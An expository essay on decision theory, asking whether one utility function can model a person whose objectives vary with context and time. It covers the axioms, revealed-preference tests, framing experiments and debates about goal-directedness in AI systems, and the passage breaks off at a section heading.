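# Whether one utility function can describe a person whose objectives are many, depend on context and change

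## The question, and what a utility function is

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, and philosophers use them to define rational choice. In the standard theory, an agent, meaning anyone or anything that chooses, takes the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility. People have long disputed whether this theory fits actual human beings.

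Suppose a woman named Ana wants to finish a report and look competent at work. That afternoon she goes to a funeral in black, speaks quietly, and wants mainly not to make things harder for the family. At dinner with old friends she is loud and interrupts people, though she still leaves the biggest slice of cake for someone else. This variation is ordinary, and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) begin *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* by observing that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. In ten years Ana will probably want different things again. Could a single function that assigns one number to each outcome describe what she wants in all these situations, both now and then?

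### From choices to numbers

A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Complete means that, for any two options, Ana prefers one or likes them equally. Transitive means that if she likes cake at least as much as fruit, and fruit at least as much as cheese, then she likes cake at least as much as cheese.

An observer can see a person's choices but not the ranking behind them. So economists often start from a choice function, which records the option a person picks from each menu, or set of available options. Three desserts make four menus with more than one option, namely the three pairs and the full set. A person could choose from those four menus in 24 ways, and only six of them match a ranking. With four desserts there are 20,736 possible records, and 24 match a ranking. So if the observer settles beforehand what counts as an option, the claim that Ana always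 picks the available option highest on a single ranking could easily turn out false.

The test is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the option she picks from a menu is also the one she picks from every smaller menu that contains it. For a finite set of options, and a person who picks exactly one thing each time, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) note in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a single ordering to explain the choices. It is necessary because removing other options doesn't change which option is at the top of a ranking. To see that it is sufficient, read the ranking off her choices from pairs. This fails only if those choices form a cycle, say cake over fruit, fruit over cheese and cheese over cake. If she picks cake from the full menu of three, the condition requires her to pick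 cake over cheese, which contradicts the cycle. Picking fruit or cheese contradicts it in the same way.

We can turn this ranking into numbers by counting, for each dessert, how many desserts it is at least as good as, including itself. Ana's cake, fruit and cheese then get 3, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general result that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. A utility function represents an agent if it reproduces the agent's choices, whether or not anything in the agent computes it. The numbers indicate only the order, so 100, 2 and −7 would work equally well.

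### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

A ranking of certain outcomes doesn't settle how to rank gambles on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two options you get. One pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. If the 5 is changed to 10, the four options stay in the same order, but the second pair now averages 5 and looks better.

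In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern filled the gap by starting from preferences between gambles. They called these gambles lotteries, each a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Their theorem needs four conditions, or axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same as before but apply to lotteries. Continuity means that if Ana ranks three lotteries as good, middling and bad, some mixture of the good one and the bad one is exactly as good to her as the middling one. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two she prefers. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

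Continuity seems to hold even when one of the outcomes is death, though that sounds wrong to many people. Most of us would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, so we apparently accept some risk of dying for ten dollars. Independence has caused much more trouble, as discussed below.

If Ana's preferences meet all four conditions, then there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

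EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way meets the four conditions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the usual interpretation of the result, that such a person behaves "as if" maximising the expectation of a utility function. The theorem does not describe how she arrives at her choices.

A friend of Ana's may be giving a party across town. The party is worth 10 to Ana, a quiet dinner at home is worth 6, and a long drive to find no party is worth 0. If the party has an even chance of being on, going has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. This is less than the 6 she is sure to get from dinner, so she stays home. She would go if the chance of a party were above 60 per cent.

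To measure Ana's utilities, we set the locked door at 0 and the party at 10, then find the chance of a party at which she is indifferent between setting out and staying in. If that chance is 60 per cent, dinner at home gets a 6. The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary. If we used 5 and 25 instead, the same 60 per cent would put dinner at home at 17, and the even gamble would average 15, so she would still stay home. Any function of the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, fits her choices as well as *u* does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

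So Ana's preferences fix her utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point. The relative sizes of the gaps don't depend on that choice, so the step from the locked door up to dinner at home is one and a half times the step from there to the party on any scale. But there is no fact about how much utility Ana had last year, and her 6 can't be compared with her brother's 5. Two people could even have the same preferences over every lottery while one finds all the outcomes rather bad and the other finds some ecstatic and others torture. Utility is also not another thing that Ana wants besides parties and dinners. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, warns against that confusion.

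### Three uses of "utility function"

A good part of the quarrel over whether people "have" utility functions comes from running three uses of the phrase together.

In the theorems, a utility function is a representation of choices. Suppose Ana always orders a meatless lunch if there is one, picks the cheapest of the dishes that remain, and breaks ties by taking the one listed higher on the menu. The only number she thinks about is the price. Her choices still fit a ranking, so a utility function represents them.

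Other people use "utility function" to mean a quantity that some mechanism computes and maximises. The clearest cases are machines. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a numerical reward function scores the system's actions. Levine points out that the objective is therefore explicit, but adds that the trained system often doesn't end up pursuing the reward itself. Saying that a person has a utility function in this sense is a claim about her brain, and her choices alone don't establish it. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* argues that when a person torn between two goals finally chooses, we can't infer that she reduced both to a common measure, because other mechanisms would also produce a choice. Ana's lunch rule is one such mechanism. The paper also objects that replying that her choices define the common measure assumes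 what it is meant to prove.

The phrase can also name a standard for judging choices. In this sense, someone who fails to maximise expected utility has made a mistake, and her mistake is not evidence against the standard. The textbook chapter *9.1 Preferences and Utility* presents utility theory as a normative theory of how rational agents choose. It contrasts this with prospect theory, a descriptive theory of how humans choose, which has to be tested against observation and experiment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly separates the thesis that maximising the satisfaction of preferences is a good approximate model of human behaviour from the thesis that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and a person could accept either and reject the other.

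"Preference" is ambiguous in the same way. Some economists take a preference to be only a disposition to choose, which makes completeness almost guaranteed, because Ana always ends up doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view completeness is a strong requirement, because a person would have to be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

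### The argument

The case against the single utility function has four premises.

1. People's choices do not fit one function over ordinary outcomes.
2. Redescribing the outcomes until the choices do fit removes the claim's content.
3. Many objectives, which context selects and time alters, explain the choices better.
4. A person with many such objectives is still an agent and can be rational.

These would imply that one utility function is not a general model of agency. One function could still describe some agents, and some narrow stretches of human life, very well. The LessWrong forum essay *applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* makes an informal version of the argument. It grants that one could in principle model a person with an "insanely complex utility function", but asks whether that model would be the most useful or the least likely to mislead.

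Ana's day doesn't yet support premise 1. She wears black to the funeral and something brighter to dinner, but one function can give black a high number at a funeral and a low number at a party. Changing over the years doesn't break an axiom either, since the axioms are about the preferences someone has at one time. To support premise 1, we need cases in which the options stay the same and the choice still changes, and the cake may be one. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, Ana politely takes the medium one, but offered only the medium and the small, she takes the small. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so no ranking of slices by size fits both choices. Kalai and colleagues take the example from the economist Amartya Sen and remark that the procedures people actually use often violate the condition.

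The French economist Maurice Allais published another case, involving gambles, in 1953. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the sure money. You then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, each with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities for sums of money fit both choices. Together the choices violate independence, because the two problems differ only in a 66 per cent chance of $2,400, which both options include in the first problem and neither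 includes in the second.

A defender of the single function can naturally reply that each case treats two different outcomes as one, and premise 2 is about that reply. Taking the medium slice is modest when a larger one is left on the plate and greedy when it's the biggest on offer. If these count as two outcomes, Ana is consistent. Likewise, getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings a regret that plain bad luck doesn't. The philosopher John Broome argues more generally that context should affect the ranking only if it changes what an option is like for the person, in which case the option's description should include that change.

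This seems right in the cake case, because Ana does care about looking greedy, and a model that leaves that out is a bad one whether or not her choices look inconsistent. But if any difference between two situations may count as a difference in outcome, some utility function fits whatever anybody does, so saying that a person has one rules out no behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the limiting case of an agent with a constant utility function, a model that makes no false predictions but also no informative ones. Premise 2 therefore needs some way to tell a legitimate redescription from an empty one.

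Premise 3 is comparative, so establishing it takes a rival account that does better, not just a list of choices that a single utility function fails to fit. Kalai and colleagues offer a formal rival in which several orderings together account for a person's choices, each ordering (a "rationale") covering some of the menus. They acknowledge that with N options, N − 1 rationales are enough to account for any choice function, so the explanation means less as the number of rationales grows. An account with many objectives can therefore be stretched to fit the evidence just as easily as an account with one.

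Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer a more psychological alternative in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people mostly act by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Ana is a colleague, a mourner and a friend, and the setting determines which role is most relevant. Wearing black at funerals is one of their examples of a rule that binds people even though it could easily have been different. Their model doesn't start with a utility function, and tastes develop from experience and culture. They don't deny that incentives work, but they claim that their theory covers the same facts as rational-choice theory and is simpler. Its simplicity is open to doubt, since they model the individual mind on a large language model, which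 is flexible enough that it could also fit a great deal of behaviour. In favour of the single function, one commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that microeconomics predicts human behaviour quite well from a very simple model of rationality.

The objection may also matter in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how designers of AI systems compress people's preferences into a single score. It cites the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as their justification, but adds that real preferences shift with time and context in ways the theorem's assumptions leave out.

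Even if the first three premises are true, a defender can answer that they describe human failings, while a model of agency describes what agents do when they choose well. Premise 4 is meant to block that answer. The usual argument against premise 4 is that a person with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off by her own ranking, a "money pump". Levine adds that competition may eliminate such agents over time. Leibo and colleagues would object to an earlier step in this argument. They regard listing the options, working out the consequences and taking the option with the highest expected value as a procedure that people learn and that a community treats as fitting for some occasions. Ana might use it to compare mortgages and never think of it at a funeral. Whether she is less rational at the funeral depends on what rationality requires, and the two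 sides disagree about that.

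## Why any behaviour maximises some function, and when the claim has content

We can make the worry behind premise 2 precise, because a short recipe produces a utility function for any behaviour at all.

### The construction

An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Take any policy, and score each action *a* after each history *h* like this:

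U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of its scores. If it follows the policy for 100 steps, it gets 100. No other behaviour could get more, since no step is worth more than 1, so the policy maximises utility.

This works for any policy, however stupid. Consider a robot with no sensors or plans, whose motor makes it twitch once a second. If the function gives one point per twitch, the robot scores 100 in 100 seconds, and would score 99 if it took one second off to do something useful. Twitching therefore maximises the function. A rock also maximises a function built this way, and so does Ana, whatever she does at funerals and dinners.

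Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a version of the construction, noted that it is trivial, and concluded that any agent can take the form of a utility maximiser. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it against a popular argument that a very capable AI system will obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue some goal, perhaps at our expense. Shah replied that the twitching robot also maximises expected utility and isn't pursuing anything. To conclude that a system has a goal, you need to know more about it than that some function fits its behaviour.

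The recipe needs a repair when the agent's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose the robot stands at the top of a staircase, and its twitching will tip it down the stairs and break it after three seconds. Following its policy earns 3. If it stepped back in the first second and twitched for the other 99, it would earn 99, so the robot's actual behaviour no longer maximises the function. The repair is to score every later step 0 once the agent has departed from its policy. Stepping back then earns nothing, and twitching down the stairs is optimal again. Dewey's version already does this, because it gives 1 to a history in which every action matches the policy and 0 to any other. A minor drawback is that all actions score 0 after a departure, so whatever the policy would do next is still optimal but no better than any alternative.

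Random behaviour also maximises some function. If a robot tosses a coin to decide between left and right, we can assign both actions a value of 1. The robot is then indifferent between them, so tossing a coin is as good a way to choose as any. But we can't work out the odds of each action from the function.

The axioms don't rule any of this out, because Ana's behaviour can violate them only if she faces the same outcomes more than once and ranks them differently. If the outcomes are complete histories, she never faces the same one twice. If the world is also deterministic, her choices rank one history above all the others she could have had, and nothing she does later can contradict that ranking. Her behaviour can't violate the axioms about lotteries either, because the record contains no lotteries.

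The construction also gives us no way to predict what anyone will do, because we can't work out the utility of an action until we have run the policy to see whether it would take that action. Nor does the function explain the behaviour, since it is defined in terms of that behaviour.

### Writing the context into the outcome

Hardly anyone defends the single utility function by scoring whole histories. A more natural defence starts from a function that depends on context, u(outcome, context), and writes the context into the outcome. For Ana's clothes, say, u gives black 1 and bright 0 at a funeral, and the reverse at dinner. Now let the outcomes be pairs, such as "black at a funeral" and "black at dinner", and define

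v(outcome with context) = u(outcome, context).

This *v* is a single function on a single list of outcomes, and it reproduces all of Ana's choices of clothes. The same step works for any number of contexts. So as long as Ana chooses only within a context, saying that she has a different utility function in each context is the same as saying that she has one utility function that takes context as an input.

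A single function also compares outcomes across contexts. Adding 1,000 to both funeral numbers, or multiplying both dinner numbers by seven, doesn't change how Ana dresses. We can choose the scale and the zero point separately within each context, so ten contexts give twenty arbitrary constants. A single von Neumann–Morgenstern function has only two. Ana's choices across contexts have to determine the other eighteen, for example whether she would miss the dinner to attend the funeral, or what gamble between the two she would accept. If she makes these choices consistently, the single function describes something that ten separate ones don't, but it adds nothing if she never makes them or makes them differently each time.

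Letting the menu count as context removes even this. "The medium slice, with a larger one left on the plate" can occur only on a menu that has a larger slice. If we tag each option with its whole menu, no outcome appears on two menus, so independence of irrelevant alternatives can't fail. All 20,736 possible records of choice from four desserts then fit a ranking, whereas only 24 do without the tags.

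### When two outcomes may count as different

John Broome illustrates his rule for redescribing outcomes with a man called Maurice, who has three ways to spend a holiday. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function on the three holidays fits them.

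Splitting "home" into two outcomes removes the cycle. Maurice then ranks home after turning down Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down the mountains. Broome allows the split only if it is rational to prefer one of the two stays at home to the other. Cowardice seems like a decent reason for that preference, so Maurice can make the split. Someone who just said that home is different when Rome is an option, without giving a reason, could not.

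This rule restores the content of the axioms, but to apply it we have to know which differences can justify a preference, and utility theory doesn't cover that. The rule is especially awkward for people who think that no preference is unreasonable in itself, because they have no grounds for objecting when somebody distinguishes a fourth outcome, or any number of further ones.

The philosopher James Dreier thought that splitting outcomes finely raises a deeper problem than the counterexamples it was meant to answer. In Maurice's case, nobody can offer him a choice between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains. So his choices alone can't show that he lacks the preference his defender attributes to him, or that his preferences form a cycle. We could ask him, and if he says the two are the same to him, the defence fails, but then we are relying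 on evidence other than his choices.

Dreier also thought it misleading to read decision theory as advice to maximise expected utility. Someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximise, and someone who obeys them is already maximising one, so the useful advice is to obey the axioms. If outcomes can be split without limit, that advice is useless too, because nobody can fail to follow it.

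Economists make a version of this argument about models of "bounded rationality", in which people choose by rough methods. They often object that a standard model could produce the same behaviour if it gave people suitable tastes. Spiegler (2011), in *‘But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?’*, examines this objection using a market with boundedly rational consumers. He argues that even when a standard model seems to reproduce the behaviour, it tends to come with unwarranted "extra baggage", and that people who propose such models in response should face a greater burden of proof.

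In an invented case, Ana chooses between phone companies by asking one customer of each what last month's bill was, and she signs up with the company whose customer had the lowest bill. She often ends up with an expensive company that happened to have one cheap customer. A defender of the standard model can reproduce her choices by assuming she has a private liking for whichever company she picks. But that liking would also imply that showing her the companies' average bills won't change her mind, and that the expensive company is serving her well. Nobody had any evidence for either claim before the defender assumed the liking, and the first is easy to check by showing her the averages.

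I think the most useful test of a redescription is whether it has consequences beyond the choice that prompted it, because this test doesn't require a theory of what it is rational to care about. If Ana doesn't want to look greedy, for instance, she should take the large slice of cake when she's alone. A redescription with no further consequences has only moved the choice into the description of the outcome. The burden of proof applies in the other direction too, since a modeller who has Ana ask exactly one customer needs some reason to think that people do that.

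### Snapshots instead of histories

The claim that an agent maximises utility also has content if utility can depend only on the state of the world at a given time, and not on how the world got there. States can recur, so the agent's choices can contradict each other.

Suppose the twitching robot has an arm that is either up or down. Each second it could leave the arm where it is, but it always moves it. If one position were worth more than the other, the robot would do better to stay in it. So the only utility function on arm positions that fits the robot gives both the same value, and that function would fit any other behaviour equally well. Defining utility on arm positions rules out the elaborate function of the first construction and shows that the robot isn't aiming at any position of its arm.

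This depends on fixing the list of features beforehand. If the state includes a clock reading, "arm up at one second past noon" happens only once, so we can again assign the value 1 to whatever the robot does. Including a full record of the past would have the same effect.

Restricting utility to snapshots also excludes many ordinary motives. Ana would rather win a chess trophy than receive it through a clerical error, even though she ends up with the same trophy. She also wants to keep her promises, and whether an act keeps a promise depends on what she said earlier. Shah similarly concedes that functions on snapshots can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility function would be of that kind. The hypothesis that people maximise a function on snapshots is therefore clear but probably false. If the function can depend on whole histories,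 the hypothesis can't be false, because any behaviour maximises some such function.

### Simplicity

In a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepted that some utility function fits the twitching robot, but asked when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser. It clearly is for a chess program. You could predict the program's next move by working through its code with pencil and paper, but you would do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win.

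Fernandez also states the idea in terms of program length. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that a utility function scores as 1. The second program is far longer and no more accurate, and Fernandez compares its made-up utility function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as maximising something, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

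Suppose Ana makes 25 yes-or-no choices, which can be listed in 25 binary digits. The constructed function has to store the same 25 answers plus an instruction to maximise, so it is no shorter than the list, and it doesn't predict her 26th choice. The rule "she takes the cheapest meatless dish" fits on one line and does predict the 26th choice.

One difficulty with the definition is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a very long record but could easily matter for 25 choices. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. The version about good ideas avoids that problem but depends on what the observer knows. Shah pointed out that many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops were pursuing goals. That may be the best model available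 to someone with no idea how a laptop works, but it reflects how little the relatives know about laptops.

Even so, simplicity helps explain why it matters whether something in the agent computes the function. Shah expected a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because a system can store only a fairly simple function. The constructed function would usually be too big to store.

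*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a policy is. Some of its tests use artificial environments with ten states and four actions in each, which allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different policies that always take the same action in the same state. Every one of them is optimal for some reward function, so that fact alone cannot distinguish the goal-directed ones. The paper therefore compares how likely a policy is to result from picking a policy at random with how likely it is to result from picking a reward function at random and then working out a nearly optimal policy for it. The higher the second probability is relative to the first, the more goal-directed the policy counts as. The paper also uses "sparse" reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, so that an agent has to plan several steps ahead to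 do well.

To estimate the ratio, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 of these environments, solved half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the solved policies from the random ones. The most informative feature was whether the policy kept the agent stuck in one state. Policies rated as more goal-directed got stuck less and reached more of the environment. These are toy environments, and the ratings depend on which reward functions the researchers thought likely beforehand. That dependence seems unavoidable, because if every reward function were equally admissible and we asked only whether one of them fits, all 1,048,576 policies would pass.

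### A test that people can fail

Economists have had an exact test for purchases since 1967, when Sydney Afriat proved the theorem behind it. The test adopts two of the restrictions we need. The first is that an outcome is a bundle of goods, and the same bundle is the same outcome whatever the prices were. The second is that more is better, which excludes the constant function.

Suppose Ana spends a budget on apples and pears several times, at different prices. If she buys bundle *x* when she could have afforded bundle *y*, she reveals that *x* is at least as good as *y* to her. If *y* cost less than *x*, she reveals that *x* is strictly better, because she could have had *y* and a bit more. Since a ranking is transitive, we can chain these comparisons. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions between them. If her purchases reveal, directly or through a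 chain, that *x* is at least as good as *y*, she must never buy *y* when *x* is strictly cheaper.

By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function on which more is better fits all of them. If any such function fits, a continuous and concave one does too (concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less). Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the intermediate step, which also shows how to build the function. Write xₜ for the bundle Ana bought on occasion *t* and pₜ for the prices. Look for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*,

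uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here pₜ · x is the cost of bundle *x* at the prices on occasion *t*, and λₜ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to Ana that day. If we find such numbers, we can define the utility of any bundle *x* as the smallest value, over all the occasions, of

uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ).

Any bundle she could have afforded on occasion *t* cost no more than xₜ, so the second term is zero or negative and the bundle's utility is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that xₜ itself has utility uₜ. So on every occasion she bought the best bundle she could afford. The hard part of the theorem is proving that the numbers exist whenever GARP holds.

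The following buyer fails the test. On Monday, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and he buys one apple and two pears for 5. Two apples and one pear would have cost 4. On Tuesday, the prices are reversed, and he buys two apples and one pear, again for 5. Monday's bundle would have cost 4 that day.

| | Prices (apple, pear) | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
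| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

So on Monday he reveals that he prefers one apple and two pears to two apples and one pear, and on Tuesday he reveals the reverse. On Monday he could also have bought three apples and one pear for the same 5, which is Tuesday's bundle plus an apple. If more is better, no utility function on bundles fits both purchases.

Afriat also devised an index of how bad a violation is. We multiply what the buyer spent by some fraction *e*, and count another bundle as one he turned down only if it cost no more than that reduced amount. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Here the other bundle cost 4 when he spent 5, so the contradiction survives for any *e* above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8. The index is therefore 0.8, and the buyer behaves as if he wasted up to a fifth of his money. A record with no violations scores 1.

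We could still describe him as maximising a utility function if we assumed that he enjoys fruit more when it is expensive, or that he preferred pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday. Either might be true, but each gives up an assumption the test relied on, and each needs its own evidence. A test can also be too easy to pass. If prices had stayed the same and only his budget had changed, none of his choices could have violated GARP, because a smaller budget would never have covered a bundle he bought with a larger one.

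### How close people come

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment of this kind in the Netherlands with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, the computer drew a random straight line on a graph and the subject chose a point on it. That choice set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. Only one account would count, and each was equally likely to be the one. The slope of the line determined how many points in one account the subject had to give up for each extra point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the subject for it, at four points to the euro.

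The average index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues report in their online appendix that 269 subjects, or 22.8 per cent, had no violations, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for being close enough to consistent. A quarter scored 0.808 or less, which is about as bad as the fruit buyer or worse. The index is a rather strict measure because it reflects the worst contradiction in a person's record. On another measure, dropping two or three of a typical subject's 25 choices left a consistent set.

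To see how someone with no preferences would score, the researchers simulated 25,000 subjects who picked points on the lines at random. Their average score was 0.659, and all of them violated GARP at least once. More than half of the real subjects scored above 0.925, compared with about five per cent of the simulated ones. So the test was hard to pass by luck, and most people came much closer to maximising some function than they would have by choosing at random, although more than three quarters of the real subjects still failed the exact test.

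This is good evidence for a single utility function within one task, but it tells us very little about Ana's day, because the experiment held fixed the things that supposedly switch her objectives. Everybody faced the same screen and the same two accounts, and each subject had one role. Choi and colleagues make the point formally by supposing that a person's utility depends on the two amounts and on some unobserved factor ω, such as a reference point or the time. The person's choices will still satisfy GARP if ω stays fixed during the experiment, but may violate it if ω changes.

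A high score also doesn't mean that someone chose well, or that she computed a utility. A subject who put every point in the blue account in every round would score 1, because she would be maximising the number of blue points. But when the line offered fewer blue points than red, she might be taking an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. Since the two accounts were equally likely to count, this is hard to see as anything but a mistake. To detect it, the researchers combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the colours were swapped, and the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people put nearly everything in the same account every time, so most of the drop came from less extreme versions of the error. A subject who always kept the two accounts equal would also score 1 without computing a utility, since she would only need to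 find the point where the line crosses the diagonal. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may be consistent because they use simple rules to cope with a hard problem, in which case the ordering we infer may not be their true one.

The consistency scores seemed to be related to wealth outside the experiment. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after the researchers allowed for income, education and several other differences. This doesn't establish that consistency makes people rich, but it makes it harder to dismiss the index as an artefact of the experimental task, in which people dragged a pointer along a line.

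### Consistency as a training target

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using the same mathematics to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A trainer would invent budget problems, ask the model to divide the money, and penalise it by 1 minus the Afriat index. The fruit buyer's penalty would be 0.2. Nobody has to label the right answers, since the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another. Answering the same problem differently when the wording changes also counts as a violation. Andrews suggests similar penalties for probabilities that would let a bettor make a guaranteed profit from the model, and for investment choices that no combination of beliefs and utilities could explain.

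Language models may not need much help with the easy version. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, averaged above 0.997 on budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others, which was better than people do in comparable experiments. Those problems involved only two goods and few budgets, so the penalty may have more effect on harder ones. Andrews also stresses that a penalty of zero guarantees only that some utility function fits the model's answers, and that function could be terrible.

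In Andrews's proposal, the trainer gives the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and checks consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. With people, we also have to decide which choices to test together. Each of the fruit buyer's purchases passes the test by itself, and he fails only if we require his preferences to be the same on Monday and Tuesday.

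## Choices that depend on context

The Dutch experiment changed only the budget from one round to the next. Other experiments keep the options the same and change the context. They may change the menu, so that Ana sees the same two desserts with or without a third. They may change the description of the options, and with it the reference point, which is the level from which she measures gains and losses. Or they may change the method of asking, for example by having her price each dessert instead of picking one. Her choice depends on context if she ranks the same options differently after such a change. Premise 1 relies on cases like these.

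### The diner and the frog's legs

In 1957 the mathematician Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a man who walks into a modest restaurant in a strange city. The waiter offers him salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4. In a first-rate restaurant he would order steak, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders the salmon. The waiter then comes back to say that the kitchen also has frog's legs. The man detests them, but he changes his order to steak. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) has a variant in which a lady visits different restaurants on successive evenings.

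This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because he picks steak from the larger menu and salmon from the smaller one. Yet he seems sensible. Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 10 to him, a ruined one 2, and salmon 6 whoever cooks it. At first he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the chef is good, so steak has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and he takes the salmon. A kitchen that serves frog's legs probably has a trained chef, so when he sees them on the menu he raises the chance to 70 per cent. The expected utility of steak is then 7.6, and he takes the steak. His choice changed because he learned something about the chef from the menu, while his utilities stayed the same.

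In a similar example from Amartya Sen, you would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you go home, because you have learned something about them. In the cake example, Ana learns nothing from the larger slice, but its presence changes what taking the medium slice means. Sen concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

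So some menu effects are reasonable, and a single function can describe them if its outcomes include the quality of the cooking or the politeness of the choice. We can also test these explanations. If the man already knows the restaurant well, frog's legs on the menu shouldn't affect his order. If they still do, the explanation that he uses them to judge the cooking is wrong.

### Lives saved and lives lost

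In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the second.

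A single reference-dependent function can produce both majorities. Such a function, v(x − r), values an outcome x by its difference from a reference point r. Suppose a gain of *g* lives is worth √g and a loss of *l* lives is worth −2√l. The first wording suggests counting from everyone dying. Saving 200 people is then worth √200, about 14, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, about 8, so the function favours the sure programme. The second wording suggests counting from nobody dying. The 400 sure deaths are then worth −2√400 = −40, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −2√600, about −33, so the same function favours the gamble.

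Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier, works this way. It also replaces each probability with a weight, and small probabilities usually count for more than they should.

The function can be tested only if we can say where the reference point is before we see the choice. Here the wording makes that fairly easy. But if the modeller may pick *r* after seeing the choice, this is close to writing the context into the outcome. The students are also hard to defend in the way Sen defends the polite guest, because they learn nothing new about the disease from the wording. Some critics reply that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, in which case the two groups faced different options.

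### Choosing a bet and pricing it

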